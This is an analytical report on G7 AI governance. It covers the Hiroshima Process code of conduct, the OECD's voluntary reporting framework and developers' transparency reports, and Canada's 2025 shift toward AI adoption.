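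**Risk policies and security (actions 5 and 6).** Organisations "are expected to establish and disclose" their policies for governing AI and managing risk, keep them up to date and train staff to follow them. They should also protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The code recommends secure storage, limited access and a "robust insider threat detection program". These measures are meant to prevent theft and "unsanctioned release", so a company that publishes its weights on purpose, as Meta did with Llama 2 in the summer of 2023, can still follow the code.

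**Content marking and data (actions 7 and 11).** Where feasible, developers should mark their systems' output so that people can tell which service or model made it, and should try to offer tools for checking this. The action on training data is among the weakest in the code. Developers "are encouraged" to manage data quality, reduce harmful bias and respect privacy and copyright. The only firm sentence restates their existing duty to comply with the law.

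Under actions 8 to 10, developers "commit to conducting, collaborating on and investing in research" on safety and reducing risks. They should prioritise systems that help with climate change, health and education, and "are encouraged to contribute" to international technical standards. The code sets no spending amount or budget share for this work.

The code mostly uses its strongest verb, "commit", for things that are hard to measure, such as paying attention to risks and investing in research. It usually uses "should" for tasks that an outsider could check, such as publishing a report or arranging an external test. A company could therefore keep most of its commitments without changing much.

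### The principles for everyone else

The developers' principles cover only part of the chain between a model and the people it affects. A hospital that buys an AI system to summarise patient records can't secure the model's weights or filter its training data, but it does choose what the system is for and who checks the summaries.

In December the ministers added principles for all AI actors, which extend the same 11 headings to such organisations, and to users, "when and as relevant and appropriate". The text says some elements can apply only to developers. Under a twelfth principle, on responsible use, AI actors should improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's, and they are encouraged to share information about new risks. For the hospital, this would mean training its doctors to spot invented details in a summary and telling the supplier when they find one.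 The framework says people who use open-source advanced AI are not exempt.

The code of conduct explains how developers can carry out each of the 11 principles. No one else has an equivalent code, so a hospital, for example, has no instructions for following most of them.

### The compromise that made agreement possible

In 2023 the G7 members agreed on what developers should do, but they did not settle their disagreement about regulation and left each government to decide whether to require these actions. The September statement says governments may use "legal frameworks", "voluntary commitments", other instruments or a combination. The code likewise lets jurisdictions take "unique approaches" to carrying out the actions.

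This let the EU sign without weakening its law. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023), the code would "complement, at international level," the binding rules of the AI Act. Members that preferred soft law could sign because the code created no new legal duties. The introduction also describes the actions as ones for companies to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. Governments could therefore treat the code either as a first step towards legislation or as enough for now.

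The code did not itself bring the members' rules any closer together. The same 11 headings apply in Paris and Osaka, but a developer that operates in both cities may have quite different legal duties under them. Still, without the code, the members would probably have reached no agreement at all in 2023. Japan had already tried and failed to get a common policy in the spring, and the members were no closer to one by October.

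### An example: a model that finds software flaws

Action 1's list of risks includes the ways in which AI systems can enable "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". It also notes that these capabilities can be useful for defence "and might be appropriate to include in a system". For example, a security team could use a model that is good at finding software flaws to repair weaknesses in a bank's systems, but a criminal could use the same model to break into them.

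Before release, a company that took the action seriously would first measure what the model can do. In a sealed environment, it might give the model 100 programs with known flaws and count how many of the flaws the model finds. It could then test whether the model can write code that exploits those flaws and combine several of them to take over a simulated company network. The code of conduct calls for testing at several points, so the company would test early versions as well as the finished model. It would also bring in independent testers, who may think of attacks its own staff missed.

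Next, the company would reduce the risks it had found. It could train the model to refuse requests for working attacks, or limit access at first to organisations that defend important software. Under the code, the company should document all this and try to keep a traceable record of its datasets, processes and decisions. Under Action 3, it would then publish details of the tests.

Now suppose the model writes working attacks for 30 of the 100 programs. Under the code, testing and mitigation should ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", but the code gives no threshold for deciding whether 30 is too many and no method for setting one. One company could release the model to everybody with a filter on suspicious requests, while another with the same result kept it from the public, and both could reasonably claim to have followed the code. The *Reporting Framework for the International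 Code of Conduct* (2024), a questionnaire the OECD later wrote to monitor the code, also sets no threshold and instead asks developers how they define "unreasonable risks".

It is also unclear who checks the company's work. The code calls for independent external testing, but the company picks the testers, and the code does not specify how much access or time they should have. No government has to see the results before release. If the testers advise against releasing the model and the company releases it anyway, the code sets no consequences. The company might still face trouble under national law or from customers, depending on where it operates.

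Some of this vagueness is defensible. In October 2023 nobody had a well-tested way to estimate the probability of real attacks from a score on a cyber test, and a fixed threshold would soon have been out of date. But even without better science, the G7 could have named someone to receive the results, or asked companies to set their own thresholds in advance and publish them.

### Too vague, or a common vocabulary?

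The sharpest criticism of the code's vagueness comes from people who wanted the process to succeed. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a 2024 paper from a Washington think tank with funding from the Japanese government, calls the 11 items "too vague for AI developers to subscribe to or implement" without more detail. Vagueness does not seem to have stopped developers from subscribing, and it probably made signing easier. Inflection AI endorsed the code at once, and by December 2023 the ministers were thanking organisations that had declared their support. The criticism that the items are too vague to implement seems right, as the example of the cyber model suggests.

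Others object to the lack of enforcement. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) note in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that there is no guarantee companies will follow such soft law. The *AI for Good Impact Report* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, similarly notes how much the code relies on the willingness of companies and governments. CAIDP welcomed the process in 2025 but urged the G7 to turn its principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". The G7 has responded mainly by promoting transparency, through a public reporting framework that the OECD launched in February 2025.

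Defenders reply that the code is valuable because it gives countries with different systems a common vocabulary, and that it was never meant to replace law. *Diverging paths to AI governance*, a 2025 World Economic Forum article by Callegari and Alaamer, presents the process as common ground between widely differing national approaches. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the code with the G7 members' own AI rules and found that they fit together well. That is encouraging, but principles this broad are compatible with very different rules. For example, a rule that developers must test their models is compatible with "take appropriate measures" whether the test takes an afternoon or six months.

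Better evidence of the code's influence comes from people who wrote binding rules. Members of the European Parliament told CSIS that the code had directly inspired some sections of the AI Act, and American, Japanese and EU officials called the G7's work helpful to their own regulation. The influence seems to have run both ways. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, said in October 2023 that the AI Act had inspired the international principles. Governments were drafting all these texts at about the same time, so it is hard to tell who borrowed from whom. The American executive order appeared on the same day as the code, so any influence on it must have come from the negotiations, not the finished text.

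The Hiroshima process gave the G7 only part of a shared vocabulary. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who are sympathetic to the process, list a common AI governance vocabulary among the things the G7 still needs to develop. By the end of 2023, the members shared a list of subjects that any serious set of rules for advanced AI should cover. The list helps officials who must write such rules from scratch, and companies that want to prepare one set of documents for several governments. But the members had not agreed on what counts as an incident or an unreasonable risk, so two regulators could use the same words and still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

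## The OECD reporting framework: how developers account for following the code

When the G7 ministers endorsed the code of conduct in December 2023, they had not decided how to check whether developers followed it. Italy took over the presidency a month later and made this one of its priorities. In the Trento declaration of 15 March 2024, which CAIDP quotes, the digital ministers called for ways to monitor the code's application by organisations "that will commit to these outcomes on a voluntary basis". Under that wording, the monitoring would cover only organisations that had agreed to it.

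The G7's digital working group asked the OECD to design the tools. Experts from companies, universities and civil society helped with a draft questionnaire, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The OECD then tested it with 20 organisations in 10 countries, including AI developers, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems. None came from France or Italy. The pilot ran from 19 July to 6 September 2024, according to the ministers' October statement, although the UK overview gives 9 July as the start. G7 members saw the results on 18 September. The plan for the rest of the year was to reduce overlap with other reporting schemes, build an online form and create a brand for participants.

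The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Thirteen companies had already pledged to report, according to the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future*, and the first deadline was 15 April. Twelve of them had reported by the end of that month, and Amazon followed in October. Canada held the G7 presidency by the time of the launch, so the work had passed through three presidencies in 14 months without stalling, probably in large part because of the OECD's permanent staff.

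### What an organisation fills in and what the OECD checks

The first version of the questionnaire has 39 questions in seven sections, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, describe. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process. The study comes from Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group.) The sections deal with:

- identifying and evaluating risks
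- managing risks and keeping systems secure
- publishing information about advanced systems
- internal governance and incidents
- marking AI-generated content
- research on safety and on risks to society
- wider human and global interests.

Each section of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* corresponds to parts of the code. The section on identifying risks, for example, covers actions 1, 4, 6 and 10. A few questions need only a yes or no, but most require free-text answers, with no page limit. The organisation decides whether to describe a single model or the whole company.

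To take part, an organisation must be based in an OECD country, a GPAI member or another country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is none of these, so Chinese developers cannot report. The rule also excludes organisations from 13 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments support the Hiroshima process through its "Friends Group".

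The organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. Before the OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name, its staff confirm that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Organisations that commit to the code and complete the form are listed, with their logos, under a "HAIP Brand". The OECD warns that this listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

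The OECD can delist an organisation that goes more than a year without reporting, gives false information or acts "in a manner that is not in line with its submission". The last ground could in principle help hold developers to what they report. But the OECD does not check the substance of reports, so an employee, a journalist or a rival would have to spot the mismatch, and vague answers make that difficult.

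It is also unclear who reads the reports, beyond the OECD's analysts and some participants who want to see how their peers handle the same problems. Business customers could use them to choose a supplier. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people who work on or study AI, and about half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, several of them devoted to relevant topics, so awareness in the wider industry is probably lower.

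### One report: OpenAI on identifying risks

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is 30 pages, about the same length as Google's and half the length of Microsoft's. Its first section answers eight questions on identifying and evaluating risks, the topic that also comes first in the code.

The first question is how the company defines and classifies risks, including the "unreasonable risks" that the code leaves undefined. OpenAI describes two systems. Under its Preparedness Framework, it rates models for dangerous capabilities. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before further development. A separate company-wide scheme classifies risks by likelihood and impact as acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable. The answer does not explain where the thresholds lie or who decides that safeguards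 are sufficient. The Preparedness Framework is public, but Coggins (2025) argues in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that even this document does not bind the company to any mitigation practices.

On the second question, about finding risks throughout a system's life, OpenAI says it tests models before release for chemical, biological and cyber capabilities and for the ability to act autonomously. After release, it looks for misuse with automated classifiers and human review. The list is sensible, but it would also describe the methods of most large developers.

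The third answer, on testing before release, is the most useful of the eight. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. They had access to successive versions of the model for several months. OpenAI also names outside testers, including the American and British AI safety institutes and the independent groups METR and Apollo, and links to documents with some of their findings. Outsiders can check these claims. But the question was how the company decides that a model is fit to leave development, and OpenAI does not specify the standard a model must meet.

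The fourth question is whether the company uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks. OpenAI answers "yes", which is all the form requires.

The fifth item combines three questions, about risk metrics and their caveats, channels for reporting problems, and rewards for people who report them. OpenAI mentions measures such as how often its systems flag a model's output and how performance differs between demographic groups, but gives no figures. It is more candid about the caveats, explaining that some harms are hard to measure and that a risk score can go out of date when a model changes. It also has a public feedback form and pays people who find security flaws.

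In its sixth answer, on outside expertise, OpenAI refers back to its third. In the seventh, on technical standards, it names eight bodies and initiatives it contributes to but doesn't detail its contributions. The last question is about working with others on systemic risks. Much of OpenAI's answer describes its own rules, such as its ban on using ChatGPT for political campaigning, which is not really collaboration. OpenAI also mentions agreements with the American and British institutes in August 2024 on research and testing.

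OpenAI's eight answers give an outsider a decent overview of its procedures and some useful links, but they include no test results for any model and no example of a test delaying a release. A reader could not use them to predict whether OpenAI would release the hypothetical model that wrote working attacks for 30 of 100 programs. These omissions are partly by design, because the framework is meant to describe organisations, and OpenAI publishes results for individual models in separate documents called system cards. Still, a reader who already knew the system cards would learn little new from the answers.

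Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains even less. For seven of the same eight questions, Anthropic refers the reader to sections of its online Transparency Hub, and for the eighth it answers "yes". The report is 10 pages, four fewer than the one from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, according to Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions. The hub may well contain better information than OpenAI's summary. But one purpose of a yearly report is to show what has changed, and Anthropic can update the hub at any time, so someone who follows the links a year later can't be sure of seeing what the company was reporting in April 2025.

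### What the OECD found in 20 reports

Several different counts of these reports are in circulation, and they are easy to confuse.

| Date | Reports | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 | The first round |
| September 2025 | 20 | Reports covered by the OECD's analysis |
| End of 2025 | 25 | All reports under the first version |
| 2 October 2026 | 31 | Reports published together under version 2.0 |
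| 19 November 2026 | 35 | All reports under version 2.0 so far |

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20 reports in 2025, according to its abstract. The OECD's web page *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which introduces version 2.0, gives the number as 25. This looks like a slip, because five of those 25 reports came out between October and December 2025, after the analysis had appeared.

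The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that many organisations said they use red-teaming and test AI systems with other AI tools. It also found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings, that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Smaller organisations focused more on risks in their own sector, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, which covers the first 19 reports.

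Organisations described several layers of protection against risks: filtering training data, fine-tuning models, testing them in secure environments, releasing them in stages and moderating their outputs. Most organisations tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but only a few large firms had started to use watermarks or similar technical marks. Companies that sell to consumers often publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly share such information in contracts, where the public cannot see it.

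The reports show only that 20 organisations described steps towards sturdier and better protected systems. Nobody tested whether the red-teaming was any good or the thresholds were low enough. The OECD's press release (2025) went further than this evidence allows by crediting leading developers with "significant steps" towards such systems, though that may well be true.

The findings also can't be extended to the whole industry, because all 20 organisations volunteered and those with weak practices had an obvious reason to stay away. The OECD lists growing investment in safety research among its findings, but there was only one round of reports, which cannot establish a trend unless companies give comparable spending figures for earlier years. Nor can the analysis separate the code's effect from other influences. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, notes how often the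 organisations cited EU legislation as an influence on their approach. A company that tests its models because of the AI Act would describe the same tests in a report on the G7 code.

### Costs, benefits and good prose

Companies that took part mostly describe the benefits as internal. Several told the OECD that the exercise was unexpectedly useful because it made their engineers, lawyers and executives agree on who was responsible for what. Some also wanted to reassure clients or prepare for regulation, and others saw a report as a diplomatic signal that they accept international norms. The OECD paper *The HAIP reporting framework* draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, and companies that found the exercise pointless are less likely to be among those interviewed.

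Organised business supports the framework partly because it is optional. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) calls it a "promising potential tool". The lobby group likes the common format and hopes it will help make rules more compatible across countries, but stresses that companies report at their own discretion.

Reporting mainly takes up staff time, and the open format adds to the work because each company has to decide what to include. A small firm that builds on someone else's model may find some questions almost impossible to answer, since only the supplier knows what went into the training data. Participants asked for clearer guidance, drop-down menus and separate questions for different kinds of organisation. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped to develop the framework had filed a report by late November 2025,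 which may be a better sign of how companies weigh the burden of reporting.

Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports available by then and found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Even two careful reports might therefore not be comparable. Some smaller firms used the report partly as advertising.

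The researchers blame the questions as well as the companies. Many take the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer fluently while revealing almost nothing about how well it does X. They also observe that the developers under the most public scrutiny, which have the staff to answer in detail, sometimes gave less detail than others and referred readers to their own documents. The researchers are not hostile critics, as they recommend keeping the framework and improving it, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared.

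If the reports reward good writing, one remedy would be to score them. Participants strongly object, and told the OECD that a ranking would punish honesty because a company that admitted a weakness would score below one that hid it. This objection has some force as long as nobody checks the answers, but it also applies to the present system, which gives both companies the same listing. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies state which parts of their reports outsiders have audited, who the auditors were and what they found. This seems the most promising of their proposals, since it would give a company with good practices a way to prove them. But it would add to the cost, and the researchers warn that asking for too much detail could drive smaller companies away.

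### A voluntary question and a legal duty

In the questionnaire's fourth section, organisations state whether they share information about incidents with others "as appropriate" and whether they report incidents publicly. In its 2025 answer, Anthropic points to its website and adds that it has signed an information-sharing agreement as a member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A company could answer "no" to both questions and stay on the OECD's list, because the rules require an answer but not any particular one.

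California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, makes incident reporting a legal duty. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The G7 code does not define a reportable incident, set a deadline or specify who should receive the report.

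The law also has weaknesses. It defines reportable incidents narrowly, so developers don't have to report many lesser ones, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public may therefore learn no more from the law than from the questionnaire. But the state government learns about a serious incident within weeks, while the OECD may never learn about it.

Companies seem to write differently when the law requires something of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices fit the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers how OpenAI detects, investigates and externally reports critical safety incidents, and sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's voluntary report of April 2025 has no such tiers in its section on identifying risks. The comparison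 is not quite fair, because the questionnaire had no question about tiers, but that is also a reason to make the questions more precise.

The two kinds of disclosure overlap. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025), by lawyers at Covington, points out that the OECD's AI principles influenced both the G7 code and many binding laws. A company that has prepared a report for the OECD has therefore already gathered some of the material a regulator will want.

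### Version 2.0 and the missing developers

In December 2025, the G7 digital ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. By March 2026 the OECD was testing a revised questionnaire with organisations from seven countries, and it launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May, alongside the digital ministers' meeting. According to the OECD (2026), the new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It is also more structured, which should help small companies in particular, and takes account of newer technology such as AI agents. Organisations can refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing them from scratch.

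These changes deal with several of the complaints about comparability and cost, but the OECD still "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations send in.

Of the 31 organisations whose reports came out on 2 October 2026, 16 had reported under the first version and 15 were new. Nine of the new organisations were French, and no French organisation had reported before, which suggests that the country holding the presidency can recruit at home. The nine include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. Version 2.0 was meant to attract organisations like these, and their use of AI matters to their customers. But the code is for developers of the most advanced systems, and Canada's Cohere is the only well-known developer of large general-purpose models among the newcomers.

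Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google reported again. Meta and xAI have never reported. The French developer Mistral pledged in May to report but had not done so by 19 November. Amazon made the same pledge, and its only report dates from October 2025. More than 50 organisations pledged, and fewer than half had reported by 19 November. By then, nine of the 25 organisations that used the framework's first version, including Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had gone more than a year without a new report, so the OECD could delist them under its rules.

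The absence of Meta and xAI probably matters more than the number of newcomers. A customer or regulator who wants to compare frontier developers needs reports from all of them, and a company can stay out without giving a reason. Governments could encourage companies to take part by favouring those that report when choosing AI suppliers, as Bogen and colleagues propose. The OECD will base its next analysis on the reports it received by 1 September 2026. Because the new form separates the roles, that analysis should allow a clearer comparison of model developers than the first, at least among the companies that chose to take part.

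## Canada's presidency in 2025: from AI risks to AI adoption

Canada took over the G7 presidency in 2025 and shifted the group's work on AI towards adoption. The previous two presidencies had concentrated on a code for AI developers and a way to monitor it. The leaders met at Kananaskis, Alberta, from 15 to 17 June, and on the last day they issued a statement called "AI for Prosperity" (G7, 2025), which is mostly about getting more firms and governments to use AI. Global News' *G7 leaders agree on AI adoption, critical minerals, but not Ukraine* (2025) called the statement the leaders' most detailed text on AI so far.

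### What the leaders promised at Kananaskis

The leaders gave the most space to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), usually defined as firms with fewer than 250 employees. Under an annex, the AI Adoption Roadmap, members would fund programmes that help SMEs adopt AI, including access to computing power. They would also publish a "blueprint" of policies and worked examples, expand exchanges of students and skilled workers, and build trust in AI so that customers accept it.

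Canada would run a competition called the GovAI Grand Challenge and a series of "Rapid Solution Labs" on the obstacles governments face in using AI. A new G7 AI Network of officials would compile a catalogue of tools that governments could share. The leaders acknowledged that AI would put growing pressure on power grids and told ministers to deliver a work plan on energy by the end of the year. They also promised to help developing countries gain access to AI, mainly through existing programmes.

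Kirton counts 47 commitments in the statement and finds that eight of them, or 17 percent, recognise any risk. (One sentence in the paper gives the total as 49, but 17 percent fits 47, the figure in its tables.) The eight include promises to respect privacy when governments use AI and to prepare workers for changes in their jobs. None concerns weapons, cyberattacks or people losing control of an AI system. The count is generous, since it includes a promise to help developing countries with AI infrastructure and skills. Using the same method, Kirton had classed 21 of the 24 commitments at Charlevoix as dealing with risks. Kirton calls the shift away from risks deliberate and approves of it.

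### The Montréal meeting and the plan for small firms

The G7's industry, digital and technology ministers met in Montréal on 8 and 9 December 2025. The AI section of their declaration is headed "Artificial Intelligence for Growth" (G7, 2025). The main product of the meeting was the promised blueprint, which Canada wrote with input from the other members. In a separate statement, the ministers agreed on a shorter set of recommendations but only "welcomed" the blueprint, so they did not commit to every line of it (G7, 2025).

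*The SME AI adoption blueprint*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), begins with the gap in AI use between large and small firms. In Germany, 48.2 percent of companies with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 16.9 percent of those with 10 to 49. Larger firms are more likely to use AI in all seven G7 countries, though comparisons between countries are unreliable because national surveys use different methods. Small firms struggle with cost, poor broadband and data that AI tools can't use. In an OECD survey covering four G7 countries, half of small firms said their employees lacked the skills to use generative AI.

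The blueprint makes recommendations on broadband, computing power and data, business strategy, training, finance, and regulatory guidance. It also sorts firms into four types so that governments can tailor their help. A "novice" needs basic training and affordable cloud services, while an "explorer" that is customising AI for its own industry needs computing power and specialists. One novice is a small coffee roaster that uses ChatGPT to write product descriptions and marketing emails.

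Members then listed what they were doing to carry out the roadmap. Most of the items were national programmes, and several were older than the roadmap. The United Kingdom cited a plan it had launched in January 2025, and Germany cited spending since 2018. The United States listed the administration's AI Action Plan, a scientific research programme and some executive orders, none of them specifically for small firms. The talent exchange was the most international part of the roadmap, but in December it was still only a call for proposals that Mitacs, a Canadian organisation, planned to issue, partly to gauge interest.

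Canada delivered most of what it had promised. The G7 energy ministers published their work plan on 31 October, two months before the deadline (G7, 2025). The public-sector competition ended in March 2026 with awards of up to $10,000 for each winning proposal (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Innovators Selected to Receive G7 GovAI Grand Challenge Funding*, 2026). By the end of that month, three months after France had taken over the presidency, Canada had also published the catalogue of shared tools and a guide to expanding successful projects (Government of Canada, *G7 AI Challenge*, 2026). But these were small promises that a government could keep without asking anything of the companies that build frontier models.

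### What Canada kept from the Hiroshima process and what it dropped

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that the word "safety" does not appear in the Kananaskis statement. "Safe" appears once, in the title of a 2024 action plan on AI at work. At their 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, the leaders had wanted AI to be "human-centric, safe, secure and trustworthy". In 2025 they wrote "secure, responsible, and trustworthy", and the ministers used the same words in Montréal, so the change was probably deliberate. The leaders had also promised in Apulia to deepen coordination between their national AI institutes, some of which test frontier models, but they did not repeat that promise at Kananaskis.

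They did keep the Hiroshima process and mentioned it five times, but they now valued it mainly as a way to make customers trust AI and so "unlock market opportunities". The Montréal ministers also recognised the role of the OECD reporting framework and "the interest in its continued uptake", but they did not specify who was interested or ask any company to report. In their work plan two years earlier, the G7's digital ministers had intended to press more companies to commit to the code.

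The fullest adaptation of the Hiroshima texts is ISED's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*. It is based on an online workshop in July 2025 and a follow-up survey, with a total of more than 260 participants from 26 countries. The toolkit reprints the 11 principles for developers and explains how firms that buy AI can apply the three that participants most often found difficult (on risks before use, problems after release, and technical standards). This partly fills a gap from 2023, when the G7 gave detailed instructions only to developers. The toolkit doesn't mention the G7's separate 2023 principles for all AI actors, even though the G7 wrote them partly for firms like these.

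| Subject | Hiroshima code, 2023 | Canadian presidency's texts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Developers of the most advanced systems | Mainly governments, and small firms that use AI |
| Risks named | Weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, bias and others | Strain on power grids, threats to jobs and business models, exclusion of poorer countries |
| Testing | Internal and independent external tests, particularly before release | For riskier uses, buy from a trusted supplier that has taken steps such as testing |
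| Incidents | Share information with other developers, governments and researchers | Monitor the system and, if necessary, work with its developer to fix the fault |
| Public reporting | Publish reports on significant new releases | Raise awareness of the OECD framework and make its reports easier to understand |

The advice for small firms is sensible, since a business like a coffee roaster can't test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. But it works only if the supplier has done that testing. The Canadian texts therefore depend on developers following the 2023 code, and they add nothing to the code's guidance for developers.

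### Why the subject changed

Kraus attributes a wider shift away from AI safety among liberal democracies mainly to the Trump administration. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final declaration. Canada needed both countries' consent as G7 host four months later, so it had good reason to expect objections to a broad text on AI ethics and governance.

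The evidence that American pressure shaped the Kananaskis text is circumstantial. A senior Canadian official told reporters that the Americans had sought weaker language on Ukraine, which resulted in no joint statement on the war. Global News reported no such dispute over AI. In Montréal, the American representatives joined the others in recognising the reporting framework, a few months after the White House's AI Action Plan attacked "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas".

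Canada also had its own reasons. A week before the summit, Evan Solomon, its first AI minister, said the country would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and concentrate on the economic benefits (Global News, *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*, 2025). Solomon wanted to support Canadian AI companies such as Cohere and worried that smaller firms were not using AI. American policy was also part of his reasoning. He said that neither the United States nor China wanted to accept constraints on AI, and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to regulate alone.

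Several other members were moving the same way before Trump returned to office. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and argued for self-regulation. Kraus connects the French position to the rise of Mistral, whose co-founders included a former French minister for digital affairs. In 2024 Italy's G7 presidency produced a report on how small firms adopt AI, and Canada built its roadmap on that report. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI in early 2025. Canada would therefore have found plenty of support among other members for a focus on growth.

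The participants also wanted to hold the group together. According to Fortune (2025), they wanted to avoid a repeat of Trump's clash with the Canadian hosts in 2018. The leaders issued separate joint statements instead of a single communiqué. The United States endorsed the one on AI even though Trump left a day early, The Logic reported.

The G7 was similarly cautious in texts unrelated to AI. The leaders agreed on a wildfire charter that did not specifically mention climate change, according to the BBC's *Trade, a sudden exit, Middle East conflict*. The foreign ministers' statement in March was much shorter than the previous year's and left out some of the G7's standard phrases, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. President Macron said afterwards that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, "held the group together".

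Canada's economic priorities explain why adoption was on the agenda but not why frontier safety was missing, since an 1,800-word text had room for both. Canada was still interested in frontier safety, and just before the summit it agreed on a partnership with the United Kingdom that included cooperation between their AI institutes. Canada most likely thought it could work on the subject with willing partners, and that it was not worth risking a quarrel among all the leaders.

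### The dispute over frontier safety

Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, complain that governance of leading models was "mostly absent" from Kananaskis. Both work at RAND Europe, a research institute. They point out that Anthropic had recently put its Claude Opus 4 model under its second-highest safety classification, and that stolen model weights or help with biological weapons are problems no member can manage alone. They wanted the G7 to work on:

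- joint research on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities
- a coordinated process for companies to disclose information, building on the 2023 code
- shared intelligence on attacks that use AI
- export controls designed together.

In their view, members could have done all of this without losing a competitive advantage. That is fairly convincing for research and intelligence-sharing, which protect American companies as well as everyone else. It is less convincing for disclosure, which the companies might have resisted, and for export controls, since the Trump administration had just repealed the Biden administration's system for rationing advanced chips among countries.

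The argument for Canada's approach is that adoption was the topic on which members could agree. They all wanted productivity growth, and the agreement kept the United States in the G7's work on AI. A failed negotiation on safety might have left the group with no AI statement, as happened with Ukraine. Kraus worries about the shift but accepts that it could spread useful technology faster and let governments see how AI develops before they design rules for it. For example, a rule that requires one round of tests before release would be poorly suited to a system that keeps learning in use.

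This defence better explains why leaders agreed on adoption than why they needed to. When a small firm starts using AI, most of the benefit stays in its own country, so its government already has a reason to help and can do so without the G7, as the long list of national programmes suggests. A dangerous model, by contrast, can harm people in countries that have no control over its developer, which is the problem coordination is supposed to solve. Working together on adoption does bring modest gains, such as software that one government can borrow from another and compatible rules that save small exporters money.

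Delay also carries risks. Kraus warns that if serious threats appear, governments may lack the institutions and agreement they need to respond quickly. When the G7's digital ministers discussed frontier model security in October 2026, they still had no common definition of an incident. Canada probably could not have obtained strong safety commitments in June 2025, but it could have asked officials to start on a modest task such as drafting that definition, since requests of that kind seldom cause a summit to fail.

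### Work below the leaders' level

Technical work continued through the year, some of it inside the G7. The OECD kept collecting reports from developers. Canada, Japan and the OECD held a workshop on AI and technologies that protect personal data, and G7 competition authorities examined how pricing algorithms affect competition. Other working groups dealt with the security of internet-connected devices, semiconductor supply and the protection of sensitive research. None of these groups focused mainly on frontier models.

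Most of the work on dangerous capabilities took place outside the G7. Several national AI institutes tested models together, and the United Kingdom continued to support an international scientific report on AI safety. These institutes had their own staff and could continue without being mentioned in a leaders' statement, but politics affected them too. In February 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which include the other G7 members.

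## The Evian summit of June 2026: access to American frontier models

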